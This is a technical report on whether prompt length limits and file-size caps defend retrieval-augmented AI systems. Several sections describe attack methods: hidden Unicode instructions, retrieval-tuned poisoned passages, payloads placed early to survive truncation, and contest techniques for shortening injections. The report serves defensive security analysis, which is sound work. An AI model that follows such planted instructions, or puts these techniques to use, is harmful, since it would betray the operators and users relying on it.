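# Prompt length limits and file-size caps as security controls for retrieval-augmented AI systems

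## How outside text reaches the model in a retrieval-augmented system

A retrieval-augmented system answers a question by fetching matching passages from a document store and adding them to the prompt of a large language model, which then writes the answer. Companies build such systems because a model's knowledge stops at its training, while their handbooks, contracts and support tickets keep changing. Operators often limit the text a user may submit in one request (a prompt length limit) and the size of each file that enters the store (a file-size cap). Both limits hold down costs, and some security guidance also recommends them against attackers. Their value as a defence depends on who the attacker is and how much text the attack needs. No published experiment seems to have tested different limits against attackers who know the limit, so the nearest evidence comes from experiments that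 change the length of an input and count how often an attack succeeds.

The running example is an invented assistant that a company provides for its staff. The assistant accepts files of up to 10 MB and splits their text into chunks of 500 tokens. For each question, it passes the five best-matching chunks to the model. Its prompt box holds up to 2,000 characters. A token is the unit in which a language model processes text and averages about four characters of English, so a full prompt box holds roughly 500 tokens, about the same as one chunk.

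### From upload to answer

Suppose an employee uploads the company's travel policy as a PDF. The system checks the file's size and extracts its text. Extraction turns headings, captions and footnotes into a single string of characters, which usually includes any white text on a white background. *Input threats*, a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes a job application with a line hidden this way, addressed to the model that screens the candidates.

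Next the system cuts the text into chunks and runs each one through an embedding model, a network that turns a passage into a list of numbers (a vector) so that passages with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Embedding models can only take input up to a certain length, which is one reason for chunking. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, mention a common model that takes at most 512 tokens. The system then stores each chunk with its vector in an index. This completes the upload, perhaps months before anyone asks a question the document is relevant to.

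Then a colleague asks how to claim for a hotel. The system embeds the question with the same model and compares the result with the stored vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

sim(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the two vectors. The system ranks the chunks by this score and keeps the top k. The running example has k = 5, the value that Chang and colleagues use in their experiments. Ties aside, a chunk therefore reaches the model exactly when fewer than five others score higher. The ranking takes no account of who wrote the chunk, how large the original file was, or whether the content is true.

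The last step is assembling the prompt, which NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* illustrates with a toy application that answers questions about people's favourite books. The application writes a fixed instruction, adds the user's question after one label and the retrieved sentence after another, and sends everything to the model as a single piece of text. In the same way, the company assistant joins the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which users normally do not see) to at most about 500 tokens from the employee and at most 2,500 tokens from the store, so the documents can contribute about five times as much text as the employee.

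### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Programmers solved a similar problem in databases with parameterised queries, which send a command and the user's values to the database separately. The database engine then never executes a value as a command, whatever characters it contains. OWASP notes that systems built on language models have no equivalent. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the architecture, in which the model processes the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the user's message as one stream of tokens, with no mechanism at run time that separates trusted text from untrusted.

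Labels help somewhat. A developer can put markers around the retrieved passages and instruct the model to treat everything between them only as information, and the model's maker can train it to give the operator's text precedence. But the markers are tokens in the same stream, and the model respects them only because it learned to, so they make it less likely to follow a planted instruction without ruling that out. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a model not trained on StruQ, a scheme that marks the origin of text with special delimiters, may not respect those delimiters.

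In their own experiment, they ran 5,080 benign and hostile samples against GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal is achieved, fell from 71.4% to 11.3% after they added three layers of defence designed to stop these attacks, including one that ranks text by its source. All three models are old, and newer ones may well do better.

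The system also can't simply delete every sentence that gives an order. A travel policy consists largely of orders: keep the receipt, book through the portal, ask a manager about expenses above a certain sum. The assistant has to pass these on to the employee without following them itself. A legitimate order differs from a planted one in whom it addresses and with what authority, but an attacker can imitate the wording that indicates both.

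### Injection, jailbreak and poisoning

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the user types it and indirect when it comes from outside content. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse.

Sources differ on how jailbreaks relate to prompt injection. OWASP treats a jailbreak as a prompt injection aimed at the model's safety training, while Ahmed and colleagues count only role-play jailbreaks as direct injection and exclude the rest from their study. In practice, an attacker trying to jailbreak a company assistant must overcome the developer's training, whereas one using injection may only need to override the operator's instructions. The injected text can request something the model would do for any user, such as summarising a file or sending a message.

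Corpus poisoning means placing documents in the store so that the system retrieves them and they distort its answers. The documents don't need to contain instructions. In a medical example from NVIDIA, an attacker inserts text that invents side effects or recommends dangerous doses, and the model reports what the retrieved passage contains, as its designers intended. A document can also combine corpus poisoning with indirect injection. OWASP uses the term stored injection for an indirect injection whose payload, the part of an input that carries the attack, stays in a data store and comes up in later sessions. In the book application, this happens when somebody fills in the free-text field for a favourite book with a short note instead of a title, claiming that the other records are out of date and assigning one book to everybody. Later questions about other readers can then return the attacker's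 choice.

### Two attackers

The rest of this report distinguishes the prompt attacker, who types into the prompt box, from the document attacker, who can only add a document to the store or edit one already there.

An attacker who types an injection into the prompt sees the reply immediately and can try again. Ahmed and colleagues assume the attacker can use software to make an unlimited number of attempts. NVIDIA observes that a typed injection usually affects only the person who typed it, so the damage is often limited. It can still be serious if the reply discloses the system prompt or confidential text in the model's context.

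An attacker who plants text in documents does not need to use the assistant. They can put the text in a product review, a support ticket or a web page that the company indexes, and Ahmed and colleagues stress that these are legitimate channels which require no break-in. One document can affect every user whose question retrieves it. But the attacker has limited access to the system. In the threat model of Chang and colleagues, the attacker can add only one item to the collection and cannot read the rest of it. They can use the embedding model's public interface but cannot see the inner workings of the retriever or the language model.

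Hostile text has to be retrieved before it can reach the model, but many earlier experiments skipped this step by putting the text directly into the model's context. Chang and colleagues tested retrieval on 11 standard collections, one of them with 8.8 million documents, and found that hostile text written without regard to retrieval was never retrieved for natural questions. When they added a short passage tuned to the question they expected, retrieval rose to nearly 100% across all the collections and eight embedding models, at a cost as low as $0.21 per target question. The top-k step therefore keeps out hostile text that wasn't written to be retrieved, but does little against an attacker who has prepared for a particular question.

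A prompt length limit restricts the prompt attacker to 2,000 characters per attempt, but it does not restrict the document attacker, whose text reaches the model through retrieved documents. Cutting the limit to 200 characters would leave every payload already in the store as effective as before, provided that staff could still ask the questions that retrieve it. The document attacker is limited instead by the 10 MB file-size cap, and then by the chunk size and the value of k.

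The same person can hold both positions, as when an employee is allowed to both upload files and ask questions. The attacker profile of Ahmed and colleagues also combines the two positions. Such a person can put the long part of an attack in a file and keep the typed part short.

### Who recommends size limits, and against what

The plainest official advice on input size concerns cost and availability. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in OWASP's Top 10 risks for applications built on language models, lists fifteen countermeasures, the first of which is to validate that inputs stay within a reasonable size. The entry covers floods of requests, inputs that exceed the context window (the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once), and "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the operator's bill with a pay-per-use provider. In one scenario, a single oversized input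 exhausts memory and processor time. OWASP understandably gives no figure for a reasonable size, since the right limit depends on the operator's hardware and budget.

*Input threats* follows the same division. OWASP treats rejecting very large content as a defence against resource exhaustion, and warns that harm can still occur within resource limits. The guide does list extremely long prompts as a form of prompt injection, because safety instructions can lose their effect in a large amount of text. But it does not include a length cap among its recommended steps for handling injected input, which include normalising characters, marking untrusted passages and detecting manipulative phrasing.

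The newest edition of the OWASP Top 10 lists prompt injection and unbounded consumption as separate risks. It came out on 4 August 2026 and ranks prompt injection first for the third year in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Unbounded consumption was previously tenth and now ranks sixth, as SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security vendor's summary, says the new entry for unbounded consumption centres on cost asymmetry and the resources that reasoning models consume. If that summary is right, the entry focuses more on cost than before.

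Other guidance does present length limits as a defence against injection. The sample code in OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* contains a filter that collapses white space, removes long runs of repeated characters, replaces known attack phrases, and then cuts the text off at 10,000 characters. OWASP gives no reason for the number, which is five times the size of the prompt box in the running example. The filter truncates overlong input instead of rejecting it, and truncation leaves a payload near the start in place. The sample program applies the filter only to what the user types. OWASP's separate list for external content covers suspicious markup, encodings and common injection patterns, but doesn't mention length.

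Open Identity Platform (2026) also includes a maximum-length check among the injection defences in its gateway, a program that sits between an application and the model. The code joins the text of all messages in a request and compares the total character count with the limit. Retrieved passages count towards the total if the application has already inserted them, but the check cannot show whether the user's text or a document caused the excess.

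Two vendors give the reasoning that the cheat sheet leaves out. Salesforce's *Validate User-Controlled Data Added to a Prompt* recommends length limits because they help blunt "Do Anything Now" prompts, which assign the model a persona free of rules, and virtualization, which sets the forbidden request inside an invented scenario. Check Point's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* argues for an input-length filter because virtualization and obfuscation often need long and complex inputs. This argument is reasonable, but a cap stops only the attacks that cannot be shortened to fit within it, and an attacker who knows the cap, or finds it by trial, will prefer one that can.

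NVIDIA's advice addresses attackers who insert text through documents. For applications with a narrow scope, it recommends limiting the length of entries, parsing them and converting them to another format, and periodically checking the stored vectors for outliers. These measures suit the book application because its field expects a title. For less structured collections, such as the company assistant's, NVIDIA recommends examining where the data comes from, considering everyone who has ever had write access to it, and restricting who may contribute and in what form. A 100-character cap on book titles leaves room for about one sentence of malicious text, but any cap that allows a thirty-page travel policy also allows the same policy with an extra paragraph inserted.

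## What a length or size limit measures and where it acts

The company assistant limits prompts to 2,000 characters and files to 10 MB, but the model processes tokens, so the effect of both limits depends on how many tokens those characters and bytes become. AWS's *Prerequisites for your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base data*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud service, equates 1 KB of plain text with about 1,000 characters, or 200 to 250 words. For plain English, at four characters per token, that is 250 tokens, so a 10 MB text file holds about 2.5 million. But few of the files that staff upload are plain text, and an attacker can pick a format for which this conversion is badly wrong.

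### Where the units come apart

Text files usually store characters in UTF-8, which uses one byte for an unaccented English letter and up to four for other characters. Many language models have tokenisers that start from these bytes and merge common sequences into single tokens. An everyday English word becomes one or two tokens, but the bytes of a rare character may not merge at all, so in the worst case each byte becomes a token. A full 2,000-character prompt box therefore holds about 500 tokens of ordinary English but could hold as many as 8,000 tokens of rare characters, over three times as many tokens as the assistant retrieves for a question.

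Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has characters with no visible form. Some of them control how neighbouring letters join or where a line may break, and one block duplicates the English alphabet in characters that most programs don't display. An attacker can use these letters to write an instruction that a reviewer can't see but some models have been able to read. Character and byte counts still include them, so an instruction of 200 hidden letters takes up 200 characters and 800 bytes, four times as many bytes as the same letters in visible form.

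The counter fails if the program measures one version of the text and sends another. If it strips out invisible characters, counts what remains, and then passes the original to the model, the hidden characters don't count toward the limit. Text counted before normalisation can also end up over the limit, because normalisation replaces look-alike characters with standard ones and can lengthen the text. Its most thorough form turns one Arabic ligature into 18 characters. The safe order is to clean and normalise the text, count the result, and send exactly that string.

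Compression makes file size an even poorer guide to the amount of text in a file. Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in the current formats are ZIP archives of text files, and most PDFs compress their contents too. English prose shrinks to roughly a third of its size, so a 10 MB Word file with no pictures could contain 30 MB of text, or 7.5 million tokens. Highly repetitive text shrinks by a factor of up to about a thousand, so a 10 MB file can unpack to some 10 GB. This is mainly useful for exhausting a server's memory. Such text repeats the same few words, so it gives an attacker who wants to plant instructions little that a short file would not. Google's File Search, the retrieval service for its Gemini models, lists ZIP archives among the formats it accepts, with a maximum of 100 MB per document. File size can also overstate the amount of text, since a 10 MB PDF of scanned photographs may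 contain only a few hundred words.

Pages are easier for users to understand but no more exact. Anthropic's *PDF support* gives a typical range of 1,500 to 3,000 tokens of text per page and a maximum of 600 pages per request, or 100 if the context window is smaller than a million tokens. At that range, 600 pages hold 0.9 to 1.8 million tokens, so one document at the page limit may fit a million-token window while another overflows it. Text extraction also picks up tiny print, so a single page could contain a whole chapter.

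Text counters miss words inside images. When a developer sends Claude a PDF, Anthropic's system converts every page into an image and gives the model both the image and the extracted text. Words in a photograph or diagram can therefore reach the model without adding a character to the extracted text. The number of tokens an image uses depends on its dimensions, not on how many words it shows. According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, the Claude apps read pictures in PDFs of under 100 pages, but take only the text from Word files and from PDFs of over 1,000 pages. A sentence in a screenshot therefore reaches the model from a short PDF but not from a Word file.

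Byte limits on images do little to restrict how much text an image can contain. AWS allows 3.75 MB per JPEG or PNG, and ChatGPT allows 20 MB, according to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, while a legible image of a page needs only a fraction of a megabyte. To count the words in images, an operator has to run character recognition on them first and add the output to the extracted text.

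### From the prompt box to the context budget

At the prompt box, operators usually count characters because users can see them. An attacker can bypass a limit set only in the web page by sending the request directly to the server, so the server has to count again. Programmers should also check what their language counts, because JavaScript's standard length property gives 2 for most emoji, while Python gives 1. Counting tokens with the model's own tokeniser avoids these differences and closes the gap between 500 and 8,000 tokens, but few users could guess in advance whether their text will fit.

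When a file arrives, the server can measure only its size in bytes. This check takes almost no computation and has to run before any program opens the file. Anthropic's 128 MB limit applies to the whole request, but Anthropic suggests that developers upload large PDFs separately and refer to them by an identifier. The request then stays small however long the document is, so its size doesn't indicate how much text the model will read.

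Text extraction needs two further limits. The program that unpacks an archive should count the output bytes and stop at a maximum, because whoever made the archive can put a false unpacked size in its header. After extraction, the system can count the tokens in the text. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the guide to its search service for developers, limits each file to 512 MB and 5 million tokens, which OpenAI counts when the developer attaches the file. Five million tokens of English text take up about 20 MB, so a plain text file reaches the token limit at about 4% of the byte limit. The large byte limit makes sense for slides and scans, where images take up most of the space.

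ChatGPT has the same byte limit with a lower token limit of 2 million, about 8 MB of plain text. OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT* exempts spreadsheets from the token limit. The exemption is reasonable for tables of figures, which people seldom want the model to read in full, but it would weaken the token limit as a defence because spreadsheet cells can also hold paragraphs of text.

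At indexing, neighbouring chunks often share some text so that a sentence at a boundary survives intact in one of them. A file of N tokens, cut into chunks of c tokens that overlap by o tokens, yields about

(N − o) / (c − o)

chunks. OpenAI's defaults are c = 800 and o = 400, which turn 2.5 million tokens into 6,249 chunks and store nearly every token twice. The overlap helps attackers as much as anyone else. With these settings, any passage of up to 401 tokens lies complete in at least one chunk, wherever it stands in the file. In the company assistant, whose 500-token chunks do not overlap, a boundary would cut through a 100-token passage at a random position about 20% of the time. An attacker who writes the whole file can avoid even that by adding filler in front.

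Limits at this stage can also be mismatched. Suppose a system cuts text into 800-token chunks but uses the 512-token embedding model that Chang and colleagues mention, and its software silently drops the excess. The last 288 tokens of each chunk would not affect its ranking but would still be sent to the language model with the rest. Google's limit on the total size of a customer's File Search stores, which ranges from 1 GB to 1 TB depending on the plan, counts the vectors as well as the documents. Since a store typically takes up about three times as much space as its documents, the 1 GB allowance holds about 330 MB of files.

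The last limit, a context budget, caps the total retrieved text in one prompt just before the model reads it. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, a guide to an interface that OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on 26 August 2026, lists a budget of 16,000 tokens for GPT-4 models, which the default of 20 chunks of 800 tokens filled exactly. Developers could raise the chunk length to 4,096 tokens, but then only three full chunks fitted. OGX's *Vector Stores Configuration*, the manual for an open-source toolkit, lists a default budget of 4,000 tokens, beyond which the software truncates the text.

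Size limits at upload and during unpacking protect the machine, so they have to be set in bytes. A page limit can apply as soon as the parser has opened the file. A character limit suits the prompt box if the server counts characters after normalisation. Any limit on the model's input has to be set in tokens, counted first in the extracted text and again in the finished prompt, including the tokens that images use.

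### Rejecting, truncating or segmenting

When a system rejects an oversized file, the user knows at once and can shorten the file or ask for an exception. Rejection keeps out the whole file, including any hostile text, until somebody submits a smaller one, but it leaves the cutting to the user. *Persistent Limitations in Azure OpenAI for Multi-Document RAG Analysis* (Singh, 2025), a post on a Microsoft support forum, describes a project to index about 10,000 survey documents. Singh's team had to write its own code to check and truncate the text line by line because indexing otherwise failed. One complaint is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a rule to reject files can lead users to truncate them instead.

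Truncation keeps the beginning of a file and discards the rest, often without a warning. If a file has N tokens and the system keeps the first T, the legitimate author loses N − T tokens, but the attacker loses something only if the payload extends past the cut. Attackers choose where to put the payload, and one in the opening paragraph survives any cut that falls after that paragraph, so they don't need to know T.

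In a travel policy, exceptions, tables of allowances and contact details usually come near the end. If an assistant never receives that part, it may tell an employee that the policy contains no exceptions, and the employee has no way to notice that anything is missing.

Truncation stops an attacker who can write only at the end of a text if the system keeps the oldest part. For example, it would remove a malicious comment added to the end of a long support ticket. If the system keeps the newest text instead, that comment is the last thing it would discard. The direction of the cut matters even more when the whole prompt exceeds the context budget, because a program that shortens the prompt from the front removes the operator's instructions first.

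Segmenting splits an oversized input into pieces that each fit the limit, and retrieval then chooses among them. This preserves all of the legitimate text, but also the payload. Anthropic also advises users to divide large documents into smaller sections themselves. Because users can do this, a cap on each file does not limit the total size of many small files.

ChatGPT Enterprise combines truncation with segmentation. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing file uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, the first 110,000 tokens of a longer document go into the prompt, and the rest goes only to a search index. If several documents together exceed 110,000 tokens, the system first divides 55,000 tokens evenly among them, then allocates another 55,000 in proportion to the text each has left. With ten documents, the first 5,500 tokens of each are sure to enter the prompt. A 5,000-token file uploaded with nine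 long manuals therefore enters in full, while most of the manuals' text is available only through the index. The even division is presumably meant to give users a sample of every document, but it also favours short files and the openings of long ones, where an attacker would put a payload.

### Admitted text and exposed text

A file-size cap acts on admitted text, which is all the text that passes the caps and enters the system. An injection can work only from exposed text, which is the part of the admitted text that reaches the model for a given query.

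In the company assistant, a 10 MB file of plain English supplies 2.5 million tokens, or 5,000 chunks. For any one question, at most five of them reach the model, a total of 2,500 tokens. If the company lowers the cap to 1 MB, a file supplies 250,000 tokens in 500 chunks, and the model still receives up to 2,500 tokens. In general, for k retrieved chunks of at most c tokens each and A tokens of admitted text,

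exposed text ≤ min(A, k × c).

File size enters this formula only through A, and A makes a difference only when it is smaller than k × c.

| File-size cap | Tokens admitted per file | Chunks | Most tokens exposed per query | Share of the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB | 2,500,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.1% |
| 1 MB | 250,000 | 500 | 2,500 | 1% |
| 100 KB | 25,000 | 50 | 2,500 | 10% |
| 10 KB | 2,500 | 5 | 2,500 | 100% |
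| 5 KB | 1,250 | 3 | 1,250 | 100% |

A file-size cap starts to reduce exposure only below 10 KB, which AWS estimates is 2,000 to 2,500 words. By Anthropic's figures for tokens per page, a thirty-page travel policy has 45,000 to 90,000 tokens, or 180 to 360 KB as plain text. A cap that low would be less than a tenth of the policy's size, so staff could no longer upload the documents the assistant is meant to answer questions about.

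A lower file-size cap reduces the number of questions an attacker can target with one file. A 10 MB file has room for passages written for up to 5,000 different questions, and a 1 MB file has room for up to 500. The difference doesn't matter to an attacker targeting one question, because a 10 KB file can hold enough text to fill all five retrieval slots.

The operator can control exposure more directly through k and c. Passing three chunks instead of five would reduce exposure to 1,500 tokens without rejecting any file. However, an answer in the fourth chunk would not reach the model, and OpenAI warns developers that fewer results save tokens and time but may reduce the quality of answers. A hostile chunk that ranks first would still reach the model even with k = 1.

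Product settings can change what c stands for. AWS's *Configure and customize queries for managed knowledge bases* describes hierarchical chunking, in which the system searches small chunks but gives the model the larger parent chunk around each match. In that case, c is the length of the parent chunk. AWS's *Set up a data source for your knowledge base* also lists a "no chunking" option, which treats each file as one chunk. With that option, c equals the length of the file, and a file-size cap directly limits exposure. Five 10 MB plain-text files would come to 12.5 million tokens, so an operator who turns chunking off needs a far lower cap just to fit the context window.

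The formula also covers only one search. OpenAI's Assistants tool broke complex questions into several searches and ran them in parallel. With m searches, the ceiling rises to m × k × c, but exposure can't exceed B if a context budget B applies to all the searches together.

### Products that insert small files whole

So far every document has gone through retrieval, but several products skip that step while the documents are short. Claude users can collect files in a project, which the model consults in every conversation there. According to Anthropic's *Retrieval augmented generation (RAG) for projects* (2026), Claude processes all of a project's content in context until the total approaches the limit of the context window. Claude then switches to a search tool that retrieves only relevant passages, and the project can hold up to ten times as much. If users later delete files and the total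 falls far enough, Claude can switch back automatically. (Anthropic's page on uploads still lists the older rule that a project's content must fit in the context window.)

A plugin published through LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer, has an explicit rule. With a context window of L tokens, of which a fraction f is already in use, the plugin inserts the files whole if they and the question together come to no more than

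0.7 × L × (1 − f)²

tokens, and otherwise retrieves passages. An empty 32,000-token window thus takes up to 22,400 tokens whole, and a half-full one only 5,600. The same 10,000-token file enters the prompt in full at the start of a conversation and goes through retrieval later on.

In such products, a smaller file can give the model more text than a larger one. Suppose the company assistant inserted the full text of any file up to 100,000 tokens (400 KB of plain text). The model would receive all 75,000 tokens of a 300 KB file, thirty times the 2,500 it would receive from a 1 MB file. The smaller file would also bypass the retrieval barrier that Chang and colleagues measured, so an attacker would not have to tune its text to any question.

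An attacker who writes the whole file will keep it short enough to fit any cap. When the attacker controls only one paragraph of somebody else's document, a lower cap can do harm. Suppose a 1 MB handbook contains such a paragraph, which the model sees only when a question retrieves it. If the company lowers the cap to 300 KB and the handbook's owner trims the file to fit without noticing the paragraph, the whole file, including that paragraph, is now in the prompt for every question. However, a cap below the 100,000-token threshold also shortens the prompt by every token it removes from a file, which it can't do under pure retrieval.

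### Limits in current products

The large providers' defaults differ widely. Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, uses the same chunk settings as OpenAI and adds at most 20 chunks to the context. Google lets developers set the chunk length, and its example uses 200 tokens with an overlap of 20. *Investigating undocumented File Search retrieval limits that cap grounding at ~5 chunks*, a user's test on Google's developer forum, found that the service returns about five chunks per query. AWS's 300-token figure comes from a page that seems older than the rest of its documentation.

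| Service | As of | Limit per file | How text reaches the model | Text in the prompt by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Retrieval API | October 2026 | 512 MB and 5 million tokens | 10 chunks of 800 tokens | Up to 8,000 tokens |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | October 2026 | 512 MB; 2 million tokens, except spreadsheets | On the Enterprise plan, directly up to 110,000 tokens, the rest through search | Up to 110,000 tokens, plus search results |
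| Anthropic, Claude apps | May 2026 | 500 MB in a chat, 30 MB in a project | For projects, whole until near the context window, then through search | For small projects, everything |
| Anthropic, PDFs in the API | October 2026 | 128 MB and 600 pages per request | Whole, as text and page images | Everything |
| Google, File Search | September 2026 | 100 MB | Chunks of adjustable length, about 5 in one user's test | About 1,000 tokens with 200-token chunks |
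| Microsoft, Foundry | October 2026 | In a separate list of quotas; 10,000 files per store | Up to 20 chunks of 800 tokens | Up to 16,000 tokens |
| AWS, Bedrock | September 2026 | 50 MB | Up to 5 chunks of about 300 tokens | Up to 1,500 tokens |

Among services that retrieve chunks, the file-size limit is a poor indicator of exposure. Google allows files twice as large as AWS does, yet its service passes less text to the model at the values in the table. A developer's settings affect exposure more. At the highest values OpenAI permits, 50 chunks of 4,096 tokens, one search returns up to 204,800 tokens, over 25 times the default, under the same file-size limit. AWS's *KnowledgeBaseVectorSearchConfiguration* allows at most 100 chunks, or 30,000 tokens at 300 tokens each.

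The providers have also raised their limits. Anthropic's *PDF support (beta)*, from the period of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, allowed 32 MB and 100 pages per request, and the limits are now 128 MB and 600 pages. OpenAI raised the maximum number of files in one store from 10,000 to 100 million for stores created since November 2025. Anthropic ties its current page limit to the size of the context window, which suggests that the limit depends on how much the models can process. An operator who adopts such a number unchanged has a capacity limit, and would still have to work out how much text an attack on the system needs.

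## How short a working attack can be

Lowering a cap can exclude almost every possible input without stopping any attacks. If a model's vocabulary has V tokens, there are V^L different strings of length L. With V = 100,000, the company assistant's prompt box of about 500 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁰⁰ strings. Halving the box to 250 tokens leaves about 10¹²⁵⁰, which is one in 10¹²⁵⁰ of the original inputs. (Strings shorter than the limit add only about one part in 100,000 to either total.) But every attack of 250 tokens or fewer still fits in the box.

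Counting only the strings that work as attacks is just as misleading. Suppose a 40-token attack still works when followed by any 460 tokens. Then at least 10²³⁰⁰ of the 500-token strings are working attacks. A 40-token cap would block all of them but still allow the original attack, which is all the attacker needs.

The same arithmetic does protect passwords, because an attacker has to find the one string the defender chose. An attacker writing a prompt can use any string that works.

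### The minimum payload length

What matters for a cap is the minimum payload length, the fewest tokens with which a given attack still works on a given system. For a goal g, a system s and a success rate p that the attacker would settle for, it is

m(g, s, p) = min { |x| : Pr(x achieves g on s) ≥ p },

where |x| is the number of tokens in the payload x. A cap of C tokens blocks the attack exactly when C < m(g, s, p).

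How short an attack can be depends partly on its goal, because the payload has to specify it. An attack that sends data to a particular address normally has to contain that address, while one that makes the model print a word needs little more than the word. The minimum length also depends on the system, because models and their instructions differ in how easily a planted order overrides them.

The success rate p that an attacker needs depends on how many times they can try. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in emails, files and web pages that AI agents would read. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on which of 13 models the agent ran on. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance, an attacker has an even chance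 of at least one success after 139 attempts. Someone typing into a prompt box can make that many in an afternoon. An attacker who can plant only one file and never sees the reply needs a far more reliable payload, which may have to be longer.

Published attack lengths are upper bounds on the minimum. A working payload of n tokens proves that the minimum is n or less, but proving that it is greater than n would require ruling out every string of up to n tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰ such strings for n = 10. Most published payloads come from people who had no reason to keep them short, so the true minimum could be well below the published lengths.

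### Contests that rewarded short attacks

HackAPrompt, a competition held in 2023, gave people such a reason. Its organisers had noticed that successful prompts were often very long and that others had proposed length limits as a defence, so they made long prompts cost points. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, report that more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts. Each of the ten challenges was a small application, such as a translation bot, and participants had to make it print a fixed phrase exactly or reveal a hidden key. A successful prompt of n tokens on a challenge of difficulty d scored

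d × (10,000 − n),

doubled if the model was ChatGPT, which had proved the hardest of the three in advance tests.

Within days, participants had solved nine of the ten challenges. In an early comparison of two leading teams, one had solved the first eight, which were easier, with 7 to 24 tokens each on ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5. Those eight attacks totaled 116 tokens and would together fill less than a quarter of the company assistant's prompt box. The other team's entries at that point ran from 8 to 42 tokens. The same team later solved these eight challenges with 3 to 12 tokens each on FlanT5-XXL, an openly available model that participants found easier to trick.

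The ninth challenge took far more tokens. The application put a backslash before every character of the input, so the model could barely read it, and also filtered out certain words. One method filled the model's context until only a few tokens remained for the reply, so the model could not add anything after the target phrase. The second-placed team shortened this kind of prompt to 4,041 tokens. The winning team also began with a prompt of over 4,000 tokens, then found a different method that needed about 950. They cut that to about 500 by hand and then to 227 with a program. Their prompt was in Chinese, in which a single character can keep its meaning when separated from its neighbours.

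A 500-token cap would have stopped attacks that relied on filling the context, but it would have failed once someone had a reason to look for a shorter method. Across the competition, prompts got longer when participants discovered the overflow method, then shorter before the deadline as teams trimmed their entries to gain points.

The backslashes raised the length of the shortest reported solution on ChatGPT from at most 24 tokens to 227, so changing the form of the input did more than a moderate length limit would have. Nobody solved the tenth challenge, in which the application accepted only emoji. Neither measure would suit the company assistant, because staff need it to read ordinary sentences.

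These lengths come from attacks on models that are now three years old, and the attacks only had to make the model print a harmless phrase or leak a key. Newer contests set harder goals. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran one in which over 500 participants wrote text for an AI agent to come across during a task. The text had to make the agent misuse its tools while still completing the user's own task. A successful text scored 5,000 minus the number of tokens used. The shortest one on each challenge earned $200, but a rival could take the prize by finding a shorter one.

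The organisers compared the participants with an automated search in 29 scenarios, which paired several defences with models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, despite a mild incentive to be brief. Cutting 100 tokens added only about 2% to a score.

Researchers who write their own test attacks keep them short too. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), the inserted instructions have a median length of 16 to 19 words, depending on the task, and the texts that contain them have a median length of 82 to 330 words. These figures describe the test material, and shorter instructions might have worked as well.

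### What ten tokens can do to a model's output

Another approach is to search systematically for the shortest input that produces a chosen output. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava, Looi and colleagues borrowed the idea of a reachable set from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a machine. For a given text, the reachable set at length k contains every output that some added prompt of at most k tokens can produce. They call a model k-ε controllable on a collection of texts and target outputs if the share of targets outside the reachable set is at most ε.

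Researchers put up to ten tokens in front of Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens, then checked whether the model's most likely next token was the one they wanted. They used their own greedy search to find prompts of one to three tokens. For prompts of four to ten tokens, they used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses the model's internal gradients to decide which tokens to swap.

When the target was the token that actually came next in Wikipedia text, the researchers found a prompt that produced it in over 97% of 5,000 cases on each of three models. When the target was one of the 75 tokens the model rated most likely, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. When targets were drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, including tokens the model rated extremely unlikely, they succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7b. Among the targets they could reach, unlikely tokens did not need longer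 prompts than likely ones, and in some cases a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

This is still far from a working attack. The experiment controlled one token of output, while an attack usually has to control a whole sentence or a command. The search also needed access to the models' internals, and the models were early ones without the safety training of today's assistants. Controlling even one token can still matter a lot. Schulhoff and colleagues list a family of attacks in which the prompt asks the model to open its reply with harmless-looking words, chosen so that a refusal no longer fits after them.

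Bhargava and colleagues also proved something in the other direction. In a language model, tokens influence one another through layers of self-attention, in which each position takes in a weighted mixture of information from other positions. For one such layer, the theorem says that k added tokens cannot produce the desired output if, at any position,

‖Y⊥‖ > k × γ.

Here Y⊥ is the part of the layer's output that comes from the existing text and points away from the target, and γ is an upper limit on how much of it one added token can cancel. The attacker therefore needs at least ‖Y⊥‖ / γ tokens. A lower bound like this would help a defender set a cap, but this one covers a single layer, and a language model stacks dozens of layers with other operations in between. The formula for γ also contains an exponential of the layer's weights, so the bound may often be less than one token, which would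 not rule out any attack. Nobody seems to have derived a usable minimum for a complete model.

### Strings optimised by machine

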